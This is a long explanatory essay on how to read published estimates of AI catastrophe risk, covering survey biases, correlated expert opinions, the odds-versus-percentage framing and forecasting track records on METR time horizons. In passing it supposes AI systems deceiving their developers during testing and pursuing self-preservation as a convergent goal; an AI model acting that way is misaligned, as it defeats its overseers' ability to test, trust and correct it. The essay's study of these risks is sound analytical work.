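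A real disagreement remains after these corrections. Legg expects three to six years between minimal AGI and "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. The panel's definition falls between the two. Someone who gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and expects full AGI within six years of it, should give the panel's kind of AGI about a 50% chance by 2034. The panel's experts gave it only about a 20% chance by 2039.

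The age of the panel's forecast may explain part of the remaining gap. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

Others in the industry define AGI differently again. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, as saying in January 2026 that AGI was five to ten years away. His definition requires all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to devise something like general relativity or a new genre of art, as well as physical skill. According to CNA, executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had said by September that AGI already existed, which Legg called premature. A date for AGI is therefore of little use unless the forecaster also defines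 the term.

### Geoffrey Hinton's two figures

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given both kinds of credence for the same risk. In 2024 he put the existential threat from AI at more than 50%, but added that he doesn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knows, he put it at 10% to 20%, which divided his odds by at least four. The figure above 50% is an independent impression and the lower range is an all-things-considered credence, so the two don't contradict each other.

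Writers who quote Hinton often give only one of his two figures. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the figure above 50%. *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, gives 10% to 20% and describes it as the chance of human extinction within three decades. A reader who saw both would probably think that Hinton had changed his mind or that one of the quotations was wrong.

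A reader who is combining Hinton's estimate with those of his colleagues should use his figure above 50%, because his range of 10% to 20% already includes their opinions and using it would count them twice. If Hinton's is the only estimate the reader has, the reader should use 10% to 20%, which is his estimate after weighing all the opinions he knows of.

Hardly anyone else publishes two figures. Even the private first forecasts in the 2022 tournament weren't fully independent, because the organisers had given participants earlier expert estimates where these existed. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, recalled the debates that followed in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Some experts said they had based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters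 replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. It is best to treat an unlabeled number as a mixture of the two kinds.

### Percentages and odds

The largest effect came from changing how people gave their answers, in the study of college graduates that Grace and colleagues mention. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed several hundred members of the public through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. When they answered in percentages, their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both figures were between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

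The researchers then gave the same people eight or ten examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, with their true probabilities, and had them answer again in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, drops by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

Because the examples and the format changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered. The examples may have pulled the answers down, since they were all of unlikely events. The format may also have had an effect, because people usually see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the tournament, one commenter proposed separating the two effects by giving examples of rare events with percentages and examples of everyday events with odds.

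A follow-up suggests that many of the tiny answers weren't real estimates either. When the researchers removed the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number left. They seem to have meant "about as unlikely as anything you can name". If so, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is a reliable measure of what the public believes. Even surveys that use percentages give different results. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports that in its earlier work the median American put extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

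As of 2024, the institute hadn't tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, speaking personally in the forum discussion, expected a smaller effect on them because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another participant replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. If the public's answers fell by a factor of nearly a million, the experts' might still fall by a factor of a thousand.

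Both are guesses, but there is some reason to think Carlsmith's reviewers were less affected by the format. Those who judged each premise separately mostly dealt with middling probabilities, for which the choice between percentages and odds should matter less. A change of format might well turn an expert's 1% into 1 in 1,000, but it is unlikely to turn 30% into one in a million. A reviewer would have to give six premises less than 6% each on average to arrive at 1 in 30 million. And David Thorstad answered 0.00002% even though he was using percentages.

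Readers can test their own estimates the same way, by writing them both as a percentage and as "1 in" some number. Someone who is comfortable with "2%" but thinks "1 in 50" sounds far too high hasn't settled on an estimate yet.

### A forecast of the panel's own opinion

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute misreported a result because of how a question was worded. It gave its expert panel descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. On average, they predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

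Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" if rapid progress happens and 15% to choose it otherwise. That panelist should predict a share of 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15%, or 23%. Another panelist who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects shares of 70% and 3%, should also predict about 23%.

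The institute's researchers worded the question indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about which description fits best, and nobody can score a forecast without an agreed answer. The panel's vote will be a definite number that forecasts can be scored against. The researchers still accepted the criticism, and by early December 2025 they had corrected the report to describe the 23% as a predicted share of panelists.

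The correction can't recover the panelists' probabilities. At least one respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading the question, and others may have done the same. The average therefore probably mixes predicted shares with ordinary probabilities in unknown proportions.

The uncertainty about what the 23% means affects anyone who uses it to weight the panel's estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, which were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The effect on the overall risk is fairly small. Leaving the moderate scenario aside, a 10% chance of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 2.8%, and a 30% chance gives 4.4%. The uncertainty would matter a lot to someone who wanted to know how likely rapid progress is.

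### When to discard a number

A conversion is worth doing when the missing information comes from the forecaster or follows from logic, as with Hubinger's minimum for 2100. The more of it the reader has to supply, the more the result reflects the reader's own opinion. Different guesses about timing changed the superforecasters' converted figure by a factor of more than seven, so the reader can't use that conversion to detect a smaller disagreement. If the range of reasonable conversions is wider than the gap the reader wants to explain, the reader should leave out the converted number.

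Mostaque's 50% fails this test because it has no deadline. Hinton's remark, quoted by Fortune, fails it too. He said the probability of AI taking control is very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, a range that includes the estimates of eight of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers if Soares's "above 77%" is taken as 77%. Such statements still show that the speaker takes the danger seriously, which a reader can count as weak evidence without assigning it a number.

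The twelve reviewers' numbers mostly answer the same question. All twelve reviewers estimated the probability of the same scenario by 2070, with no condition, so different outcomes or deadlines can't explain why Ben Garfinkel gave 0.4% and Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65%. Few readers could tell, though, which estimates already allow for other people's views.

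## Who is on the list and how many independent opinions it holds

Open Philanthropy chose Carlsmith's reviewers. A foundation with different contacts could have collected very different probabilities, even if its reviewers had answered the same question with the same care. The people on a list may lean high or low as a group. They may also have taken their opinions from each other or from the same few sources, in which case the list contains fewer independent opinions than people.

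### Why a list can lean

People who think AI may kill everyone have a strong reason to work on preventing it, while people who find the idea far-fetched usually study something else. Estimates from a list of AI safety researchers will therefore be skewed high, even if each researcher reasons well. Estimates from people who build AI may be skewed low, because someone who expects the technology to end in disaster is less likely to want the job. Kestin and Soares mention that career choice could make AI researchers' estimates too low, but also that a better grasp of the technical problems could raise them.

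The available arguments can also be one-sided. A community that spends years looking for reasons to worry will probably find more of them than reasons to relax, and a newcomer who reads its work sees only the result of that search. One defender of the field replies that people have argued both sides for a long time, so few important arguments are missing, and readers can judge the existing ones directly. That is a fair answer for readers who have time to study the arguments, but it doesn't help those who rely on the numbers because they lack that time.

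Some sceptics never appear on a list because they object to giving a number. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, as saying that scientific claims, unlike religious arguments, must be open to proof or disproof. Someone who thinks extinction forecasts fail that test is unlikely to give a probability, even one as low as 0.1%. People at the other extreme can be just as reluctant. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, won't offer a percentage either. He argues that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods.

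Those who do give numbers may understate them in public, since a high probability can sound alarmist. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, said that executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. That is one former employee's account, and the evidence from anonymous surveys is mixed. One such survey in 2021 produced unusually high answers, and a commenter who compared it with about 15 earlier estimates found that it ranked around fourth highest. If fear of embarrassment were holding public estimates down, other anonymous surveys should also have come out high, but three of them had given lower figures on similar questions.

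A group that gives lower probabilities than another on one question may give higher ones on a different question. Superforecasters give much lower probabilities of extinction from AI than experts do. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked in 2026 about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median superforecaster said 70% and the median expert 62%. Raising all the superforecasters' numbers to correct for their optimism would have widened the gap with the experts on this question.

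### Five surveys of different groups

The table compares five surveys about very bad outcomes from AI. None of the questions set a deadline.

| Group | When | Answers | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | 1,321 | human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | part of a survey of 1,580 | the same | 10% | 18.3% |
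| People working on long-term AI risk | May 2021 | 44 | a future drastically less valuable than it could have been, because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them wanted | 30% | 40% |
| Researchers from a wider range of groups concerned with existential risk | around 2021 | 75 | existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| Audience of a talk at Harvard, before it began | March 2026 | 89 | as in the first row, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% band | 50.5% |

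The Harvard audience gave by far the highest answers, but those answers don't represent the opinion of Harvard. Kestin and Soares surveyed people who had chosen to attend an evening talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and the table covers the 89 who completed the survey both before and after the talk. Eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers and 13 were retired. Two more years of AI progress and the added assumption about unimpeded companies may also have raised the answers.

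The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which asked only some of its 2,778 respondents this version of the question. The research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, making it the newest large survey of AI researchers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

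Nine in ten invitations went unanswered, and worried researchers might have been more likely to reply. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If such people were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up 25.5 / (25.5 + 49), or 34%, of those invited, and the median among everyone invited would be somewhat below 10%.

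Participation bias would have to be much stronger to make the typical researcher unconcerned. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1%. For the true median to be 1%, people with such low estimates would have to be only a third as likely to respond as the rest. Nobody can rule that out. Grace and colleagues tested for participation bias in the 2023 survey by comparing how different groups responded, but no such test can reveal the opinions of people who didn't reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who leads the surveys argues that critics underrate the surveys because they misunderstand them, and some of the misunderstandings may come from a very brief write-up of the 2022 round.

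Another gap in the sample may have the opposite effect. AI Impacts thinks its survey under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew addresses from. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found that academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities. The interviews don't establish whether company staff also think catastrophe is more likely, but if they do, the survey's median is too low.

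In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could give any answer, according to Portfolio. This is compatible with the earlier result, because someone can give a catastrophe a 10% probability and still worry more about disinformation.

The 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk shows how a few respondents from one organisation can shift the average of a small list. Its organiser was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Soares leads. The survey went to about 117 people who worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy or two university research centres, or who had recently left OpenAI. Of the 44 who replied, 27 named their employer, and five of those worked at MIRI. Those five gave a mean probability of 80% for the outcome in the table, compared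 with 28% among respondents who named another employer.

The other survey from that period had a median of 10%, though it also counted catastrophes from the deliberate misuse of AI, which should have raised the answers. Only one of its 43 respondents who named an employer was from MIRI, but that explains only a little of the difference, because removing the five MIRI answers from the first survey lowers its mean from 40% to about 35%, still well above 23%. Respondents to the first survey knew that its organiser thought the risk was high, and some had been following an online argument about it. The two surveys' questions also differed in wording.

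Even insiders can misjudge opinion in their own field. In 2017 the MIRI researcher estimated that at least 80% of AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim much like one in the survey. Of the 19 researchers from those organisations who answered, 11 (58%) did.

### Familiarity and concern

Listening only to people who know the arguments about AI risk well can tilt a reader's sample toward those who are more worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, asked how well they knew various ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the term. The experts least familiar with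 such ideas were the least concerned about catastrophe.

Opinions differed widely by profession. Field asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry.

Field suggests that clearer explanations of the basic concepts would help, which makes sense if learning them makes people more concerned. Many AI experts would then be relaxed because they haven't met the arguments, and a reader should lean towards those who have. But worried people are also more likely to learn the concepts. If that explains the pattern, knowing the term "instrumental convergence" is mostly a sign that someone was already worried, and the greater concern among experts who know it is no reason for the reader to worry more.

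Field's recruitment method makes the question harder to settle. Most of the experts had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, but the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Safety researchers from a different fellowship might have had milder views.

The Harvard survey gives some support to each reading. Newcomers raised their estimates after the talk, so hearing the arguments can increase concern, at least briefly and when an advocate presents them. Before the talk, however, Kestin and Soares found no significant correlation between how much people had heard about the subject and how high they put the risk. This may be because people who knew little about AI risk but still came to the talk were probably already worried.

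Both readings are probably partly true, so a reader should give informed people some extra weight but assume that knowledge explains only part of the gap between them and everyone else.

### How a few opinions become many

Even an unbiased list can exaggerate how much people know. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that few of the people who state forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have worked out a view of their own. People may be treating each other's forecasts as separate evidence when they all come from the same ten or so people. This probably makes them overconfident, because hearing the same date again feels like further confirmation.

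The post's author then helped survey 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a related site, in October 2022, asking whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. The two most common answers, each given at least twice as often as any of the rest, were the respondent's own independent impression and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

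The organisers thought several of these people relied on similar assumptions or arguments, so they also sorted the answers into clusters. Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano went into an Open Philanthropy cluster, along with "Bioanchors", Cotra's method of forecasting AI from comparisons with the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky and MIRI formed a second cluster, and Kokotajlo alone formed a third. The fourth contained independent impressions, and the fifth contained all remaining answers.

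Anyone could take part, so the 91 are probably not typical even of the two sites. Independent impressions may also be less common than reported. One commenter pointed out that people like to say they have their own view, and might even believe it when they don't. Another said that some of the less popular authorities probably defer to the more popular ones, which would mean even fewer original sources than the answers suggest.

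In the discussion below the original post, a commenter warned that people who hear "AI is N years away" followed by some technical reasons may think the reasons have convinced them, when they are really deferring to the speaker. A speaker who holds a view is also less likely to pass on the best arguments against it.

Another participant recalled hearing from more than a dozen people, around 2018, that AI was about to reach a new level of ability. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted had told them. Those people had heard it from others, and the original source was Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. Together, the dozen people's opinions were worth about as much as Hassabis's alone, though his was worth quite a lot in this case.

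One researcher's public estimate can influence another's within days. In September 2026, newspapers reported Evan Hubinger's estimate of "over 10%" (for example, the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). The same week, according to International Business Times, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Hinton was probably reacting to a number already in the news. If so, a reader who recorded "Hubinger, over 10%" and "Hinton, 10%" as two estimates would be counting Hubinger's estimate and Hinton's view that it was not unreasonable.

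The same problem arises with language models. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey's question. The median answer was 10%, and the models' answers varied far less than those of the surveyed researchers. Language models learn from much of the same text, which probably includes earlier surveys and articles about p(doom), so their agreement is very weak evidence that 10% is right.

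Some forecasters try to report what they think before deferring to others. In a 2026 discussion of AI timelines, one forecaster gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and described this as close to an independent impression. The forecaster shares such numbers to avoid deference cascades, in which people defer to opinions that already reflect deference to others. The forecaster's view after deferring is a little more spread out and has a later median, though the forecaster admits that the two views are hard to separate fully.

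### Exaggerating for effect

If researchers know that readers will move halfway towards their estimates, they have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a researcher believes the probability is 20%, and a reader who starts at 1% always moves to the midpoint on the log-odds scale. If the researcher says 20%, the reader moves to 4.8%. To bring the reader to 20%, the researcher would have to say 86%. Sceptics have the same incentive to give a number that is too low. A sceptic who believes 0.1% would have to say about 1 in 111,000 to bring a reader from 10% to 0.1%.

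If many readers discount high estimates because the researchers may be biased, researchers can cancel the discount by raising their numbers, and readers who notice will discount more. An employee of a careers charity raised this worry in an online discussion. They found the arguments of researchers who think the risk is high fairly persuasive, but lowered their own estimate to about 5% to allow for bias. Another participant agreed that the incentive could exist but saw no sign that anyone was acting on it. People who want to influence the public also have a reason to give lower numbers, since an extreme number may drive their audience away. A reader should therefore be suspicious of a number mainly when the speaker is campaigning for something and can't give reasons that support it.

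### The effective number of opinions

In a 1985 paper on information from dependent sources, Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published a statistical formula for estimating how much information overlapping opinions contain. The formula treats each person's answer, here in log-odds, as the right answer plus an error. For a one-off catastrophe, the "right answer" can be the log-odds that someone would give after weighing all of today's evidence without mistakes.

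Let n people have errors with the same variance, σ², which measures how large their errors typically are. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if one person's error gives no clue to another's, and 1 if everyone makes exactly the same error. The error in the average of their answers then has the variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

For k people whose errors are completely independent, the variance is σ² / k. The two are equal when

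k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This k is the effective number of opinions. Twelve opinions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent ones. As the group grows, k approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a very large group counts as no more than 2. This limit exists because averaging removes the mistakes people make separately but not mistakes they all share.

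| Correlation between errors | 12 opinions | 44 opinions | 1,321 opinions | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 44 | 1,321 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Even a small correlation between respondents makes most of a large survey redundant. With a correlation of 0.1, the 1,321 AI researchers count as fewer than ten independent people, which is less than twice the figure for a list of twelve people with the same correlation.

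The formula gives the expected answer when people copy each other's forecasts. If 100 people repeat the forecasts of ten independent thinkers, with ten followers each, every follower shares a source with 9 of the other 99. The average correlation is then 9/99, and the formula gives 100 / (1 + 9), or 10. If half of the 100 had copied the same thinker, the effective number would be below 4, no matter how the other half split among the remaining nine.

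Treating overlapping opinions as independent can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose a reader at 5% would double their odds on hearing one researcher say "50% or more". If twelve researchers said it and the reader treated them as independent, the odds would double twelve times, a factor of 4,096, and the reader would end up at 99.5%. If the twelve count as 1.8 independent opinions, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.6 and the reader ends up at 16%.

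No real list exactly meets the formula's assumptions. It assumes that everyone is equally accurate and every pair is equally correlated, but real lists contain clusters. It also uses a plain average, and a reader who knew which members were more accurate or less correlated with the others could do better by giving them more weight. Most importantly, it assumes that estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. If a list leans high because of who joined it, its average will be too high even if its members have never met, so a reader has to correct for that lean separately.

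The formula doesn't penalise agreement itself. Two researchers who agree because each has read the evidence correctly haven't made correlated errors. If people hold different pieces of evidence, the combined estimate may need to be more extreme than their average, an adjustment called extremizing.

### Judging the correlation

Nobody can measure ρ for forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because nobody knows the right answer. A reader can still make a reasonable guess by asking how far wrong everyone on the list could be together. Let s be the typical size of the error they all share, and w the typical size of the errors they make separately. Then

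ρ = s² / (s² + w²).

We can estimate w from the spread of the answers, because a shared error moves every answer equally and doesn't change the spread. For ten of Carlsmith's twelve reviewers (all except David Thorstad and Anonymous 2), the log-odds typically differ from their average by about 1.0 (the standard deviation), or a factor of ten in the odds, so w is about 1.0. If a reader thinks all ten could easily be wrong in the same direction by a factor of ten, s is also 1.0, ρ is 0.5, and the ten are worth 1.8 independent opinions. If a shared error of a factor of three seems more realistic, s is about 0.5, ρ is 0.2, and they are worth 3.6.

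Adding the two lowest reviewers raises w to about 2.1. With a shared error of a factor of ten, ρ falls to about 0.19 and the effective number rises to 3.9. The reviewers count as more independent only because their separate errors are larger, and the average of the twelve is less reliable than the average of the ten. The effective number indicates how much a list improves on one of its own members, who may be good or bad.

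A reader can choose a plausible s by looking at what the people on the list have in common. Their employers are the easiest to check. The five MIRI respondents of 2021 were far more worried than their peers elsewhere, and at a correlation of 0.8, five colleagues count as only 1.2 independent opinions. The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest a similar but broader divide between AI companies and universities. But at the Harvard talk, Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the 25 people from academia and the 64 from outside it.

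Shared sources are harder to spot and often more important. All twelve reviewers had read Carlsmith's report, so if it left out something that makes a catastrophe much more or less likely, many of them probably did too. Footnotes and acknowledgements can show whether researchers drew on the same earlier forecasts. Later collaboration also matters for anyone who uses newer numbers. For example, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland went on to write *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, with several others. The two still differed on timing when they published it. Kokotajlo's median date for advanced AI was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031.

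The researchers' reasons are the most informative thing to compare. If two people both give 30% because they expect AI systems to deceive their developers during testing, their errors are highly correlated, because one discovery about deception could show both to be wrong. If one is worried about deception and the other about companies cutting corners in a race, a mistake by one is weaker evidence of a mistake by the other. To estimate the correlation, a reader can imagine learning that the first researcher's estimate was ten times too high, and ask how much more likely it then seems that the second's was too high as well. A correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 is reasonable if the second error seems hardly more likely than before, and 0.8 is closer if it seems almost certain.

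For most lists of people who know each other's work, a correlation between 0.2 and 0.8 seems realistic. The list then holds at most about one to five independent opinions, however long it is. In that range, adding a different kind of person helps far more than adding another similar one. With a correlation of 0.5, a thirteenth reviewer who shared the others' reading and contacts would raise the effective number of opinions from 1.85 to 1.86. An equally accurate outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.85.

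## Weighing researchers by their forecasting record

A reader who wants to give more accurate researchers more weight needs a record of their accuracy. Nobody has a record on AI catastrophes, so the evidence has to come from questions that already have answers. The 2022 tournament offers the most direct test, because the same people forecast both events in the next few years and the risk of extinction by 2100.

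### Accuracy on 38 questions

The 38 tournament questions with answers by mid-2025 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score matched the third percentile of participants.

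Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, equivalent to moving from the middle of the field to the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation.

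Simple forecasting rules don't help estimate the probability of a catastrophe. A rule that always predicts no change gives human extinction a probability of zero, and that forecast would have a perfect record unless extinction happened.

The institute compared participants' scores on short-run forecasts with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. Giving extra weight to the more accurate participants would therefore barely change the group's estimates.

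This doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless on long-run questions. Thirty-eight questions measure skill imprecisely, and noise weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in skill. If that share were a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, which a study of 169 people would miss about half the time. A modest link between accuracy and beliefs about risk could therefore exist, but we can't tell from the tournament whether more accurate forecasters would see more risk or less.

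### Four results about AI

The groups scored equally overall but differently on AI. Four of the questions were about when AI would reach certain scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts), and win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

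| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Each ratio is a likelihood ratio for the experts, rather than the superforecasters, having the better picture of AI progress. If the results were independent, a reader could multiply the ratios and get about 65. A reader who had trusted the two groups equally would then be more than 98% confident in the experts' picture.

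The four results are far from independent, because they all reflect AI's quick improvement between 2022 and 2025. Anyone who expected that would have given all four high probabilities. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, the fair ratio is that of a typical question, about 2.8 (the fourth root of 65), and the reader should move from 50% to 74%. If they overlap less completely, the formula for the effective number of opinions also applies to results. With a correlation of 0.5, four results count as 1.6, so the ratio is 65 to the power 1.6/4, or about 5.3, and the reader should move to 84%.

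Even 2.8 may favor the experts too much. On green technology, experts again expected more progress than superforecasters, but this time their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, in which case their better accuracy on AI was partly luck.

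### Forecasts of task length

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has since forecast a newer measure of AI ability, the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software-related tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how an agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

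A model's 50% and 80% time horizons can be far apart. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Anyone who checks a forecast of one against a measurement of the other will grade the forecast wrongly.

The panel's experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the 80% horizon at the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. The Forecasting Research Institute got similar medians from superforecasters (3.5 hours) and the public (3 hours). In May, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours by METR's estimate, already above the public's forecast for December and close to the other two.

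METR's next major results came in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The 27 hours is a 50% horizon, while the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours is for an 80% horizon, so the two aren't directly comparable. The 50% horizon was about 11 times the 80% horizon for Opus 4.5, and about five times for Mythos Preview, using the 50% horizon of 16 hours that Marcus gives in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Dividing 27 hours by these ratios gives estimated 80% horizons of 2.5 and 5.2 hours, which fall on either side of the panel's forecast.

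The rate of growth is better evidence that AI has overtaken the forecast. METR has found very similar trends for the two horizons. At 3.6 months per doubling, 3.1 hours becomes 3.4 hours in about two weeks, so AI has very probably passed the panel's figure. The growth rate is also more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

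The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. At the November pace, the horizon would have grown from 3.1 hours to eight by about October 2026. The two converted figures are still below eight hours, so these forecasts have not yet been resolved.

Superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did in the 2022 tournament, but slightly faster progress in the 2026 panel. A reader who had used the tournament to favour experts on the pace of AI would therefore have favoured the group that expected slower progress in 2026. The two projects had different participants, and the panel's experts include economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers, so the record of one group of "experts" or "superforecasters" doesn't necessarily apply to the next.

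Correctly forecasting one part of a trend is also limited evidence that a researcher can forecast the next, because increases of the same size can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Readers can also learn little from time horizons about work that is hard to grade automatically. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents succeeded 46% of the time on the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of the time on those that would take four to eight. Those rates imply a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, far below METR's 27 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that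 forecasts extending METR's trend badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam is right about what AI can do now, but the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from March to October, so real-world ability is also growing quickly.

METR has also tried to measure judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster with an excellent record on time horizons may be no better than others at predicting when AI will improve at this kind of work.

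### Forecasters who grade themselves

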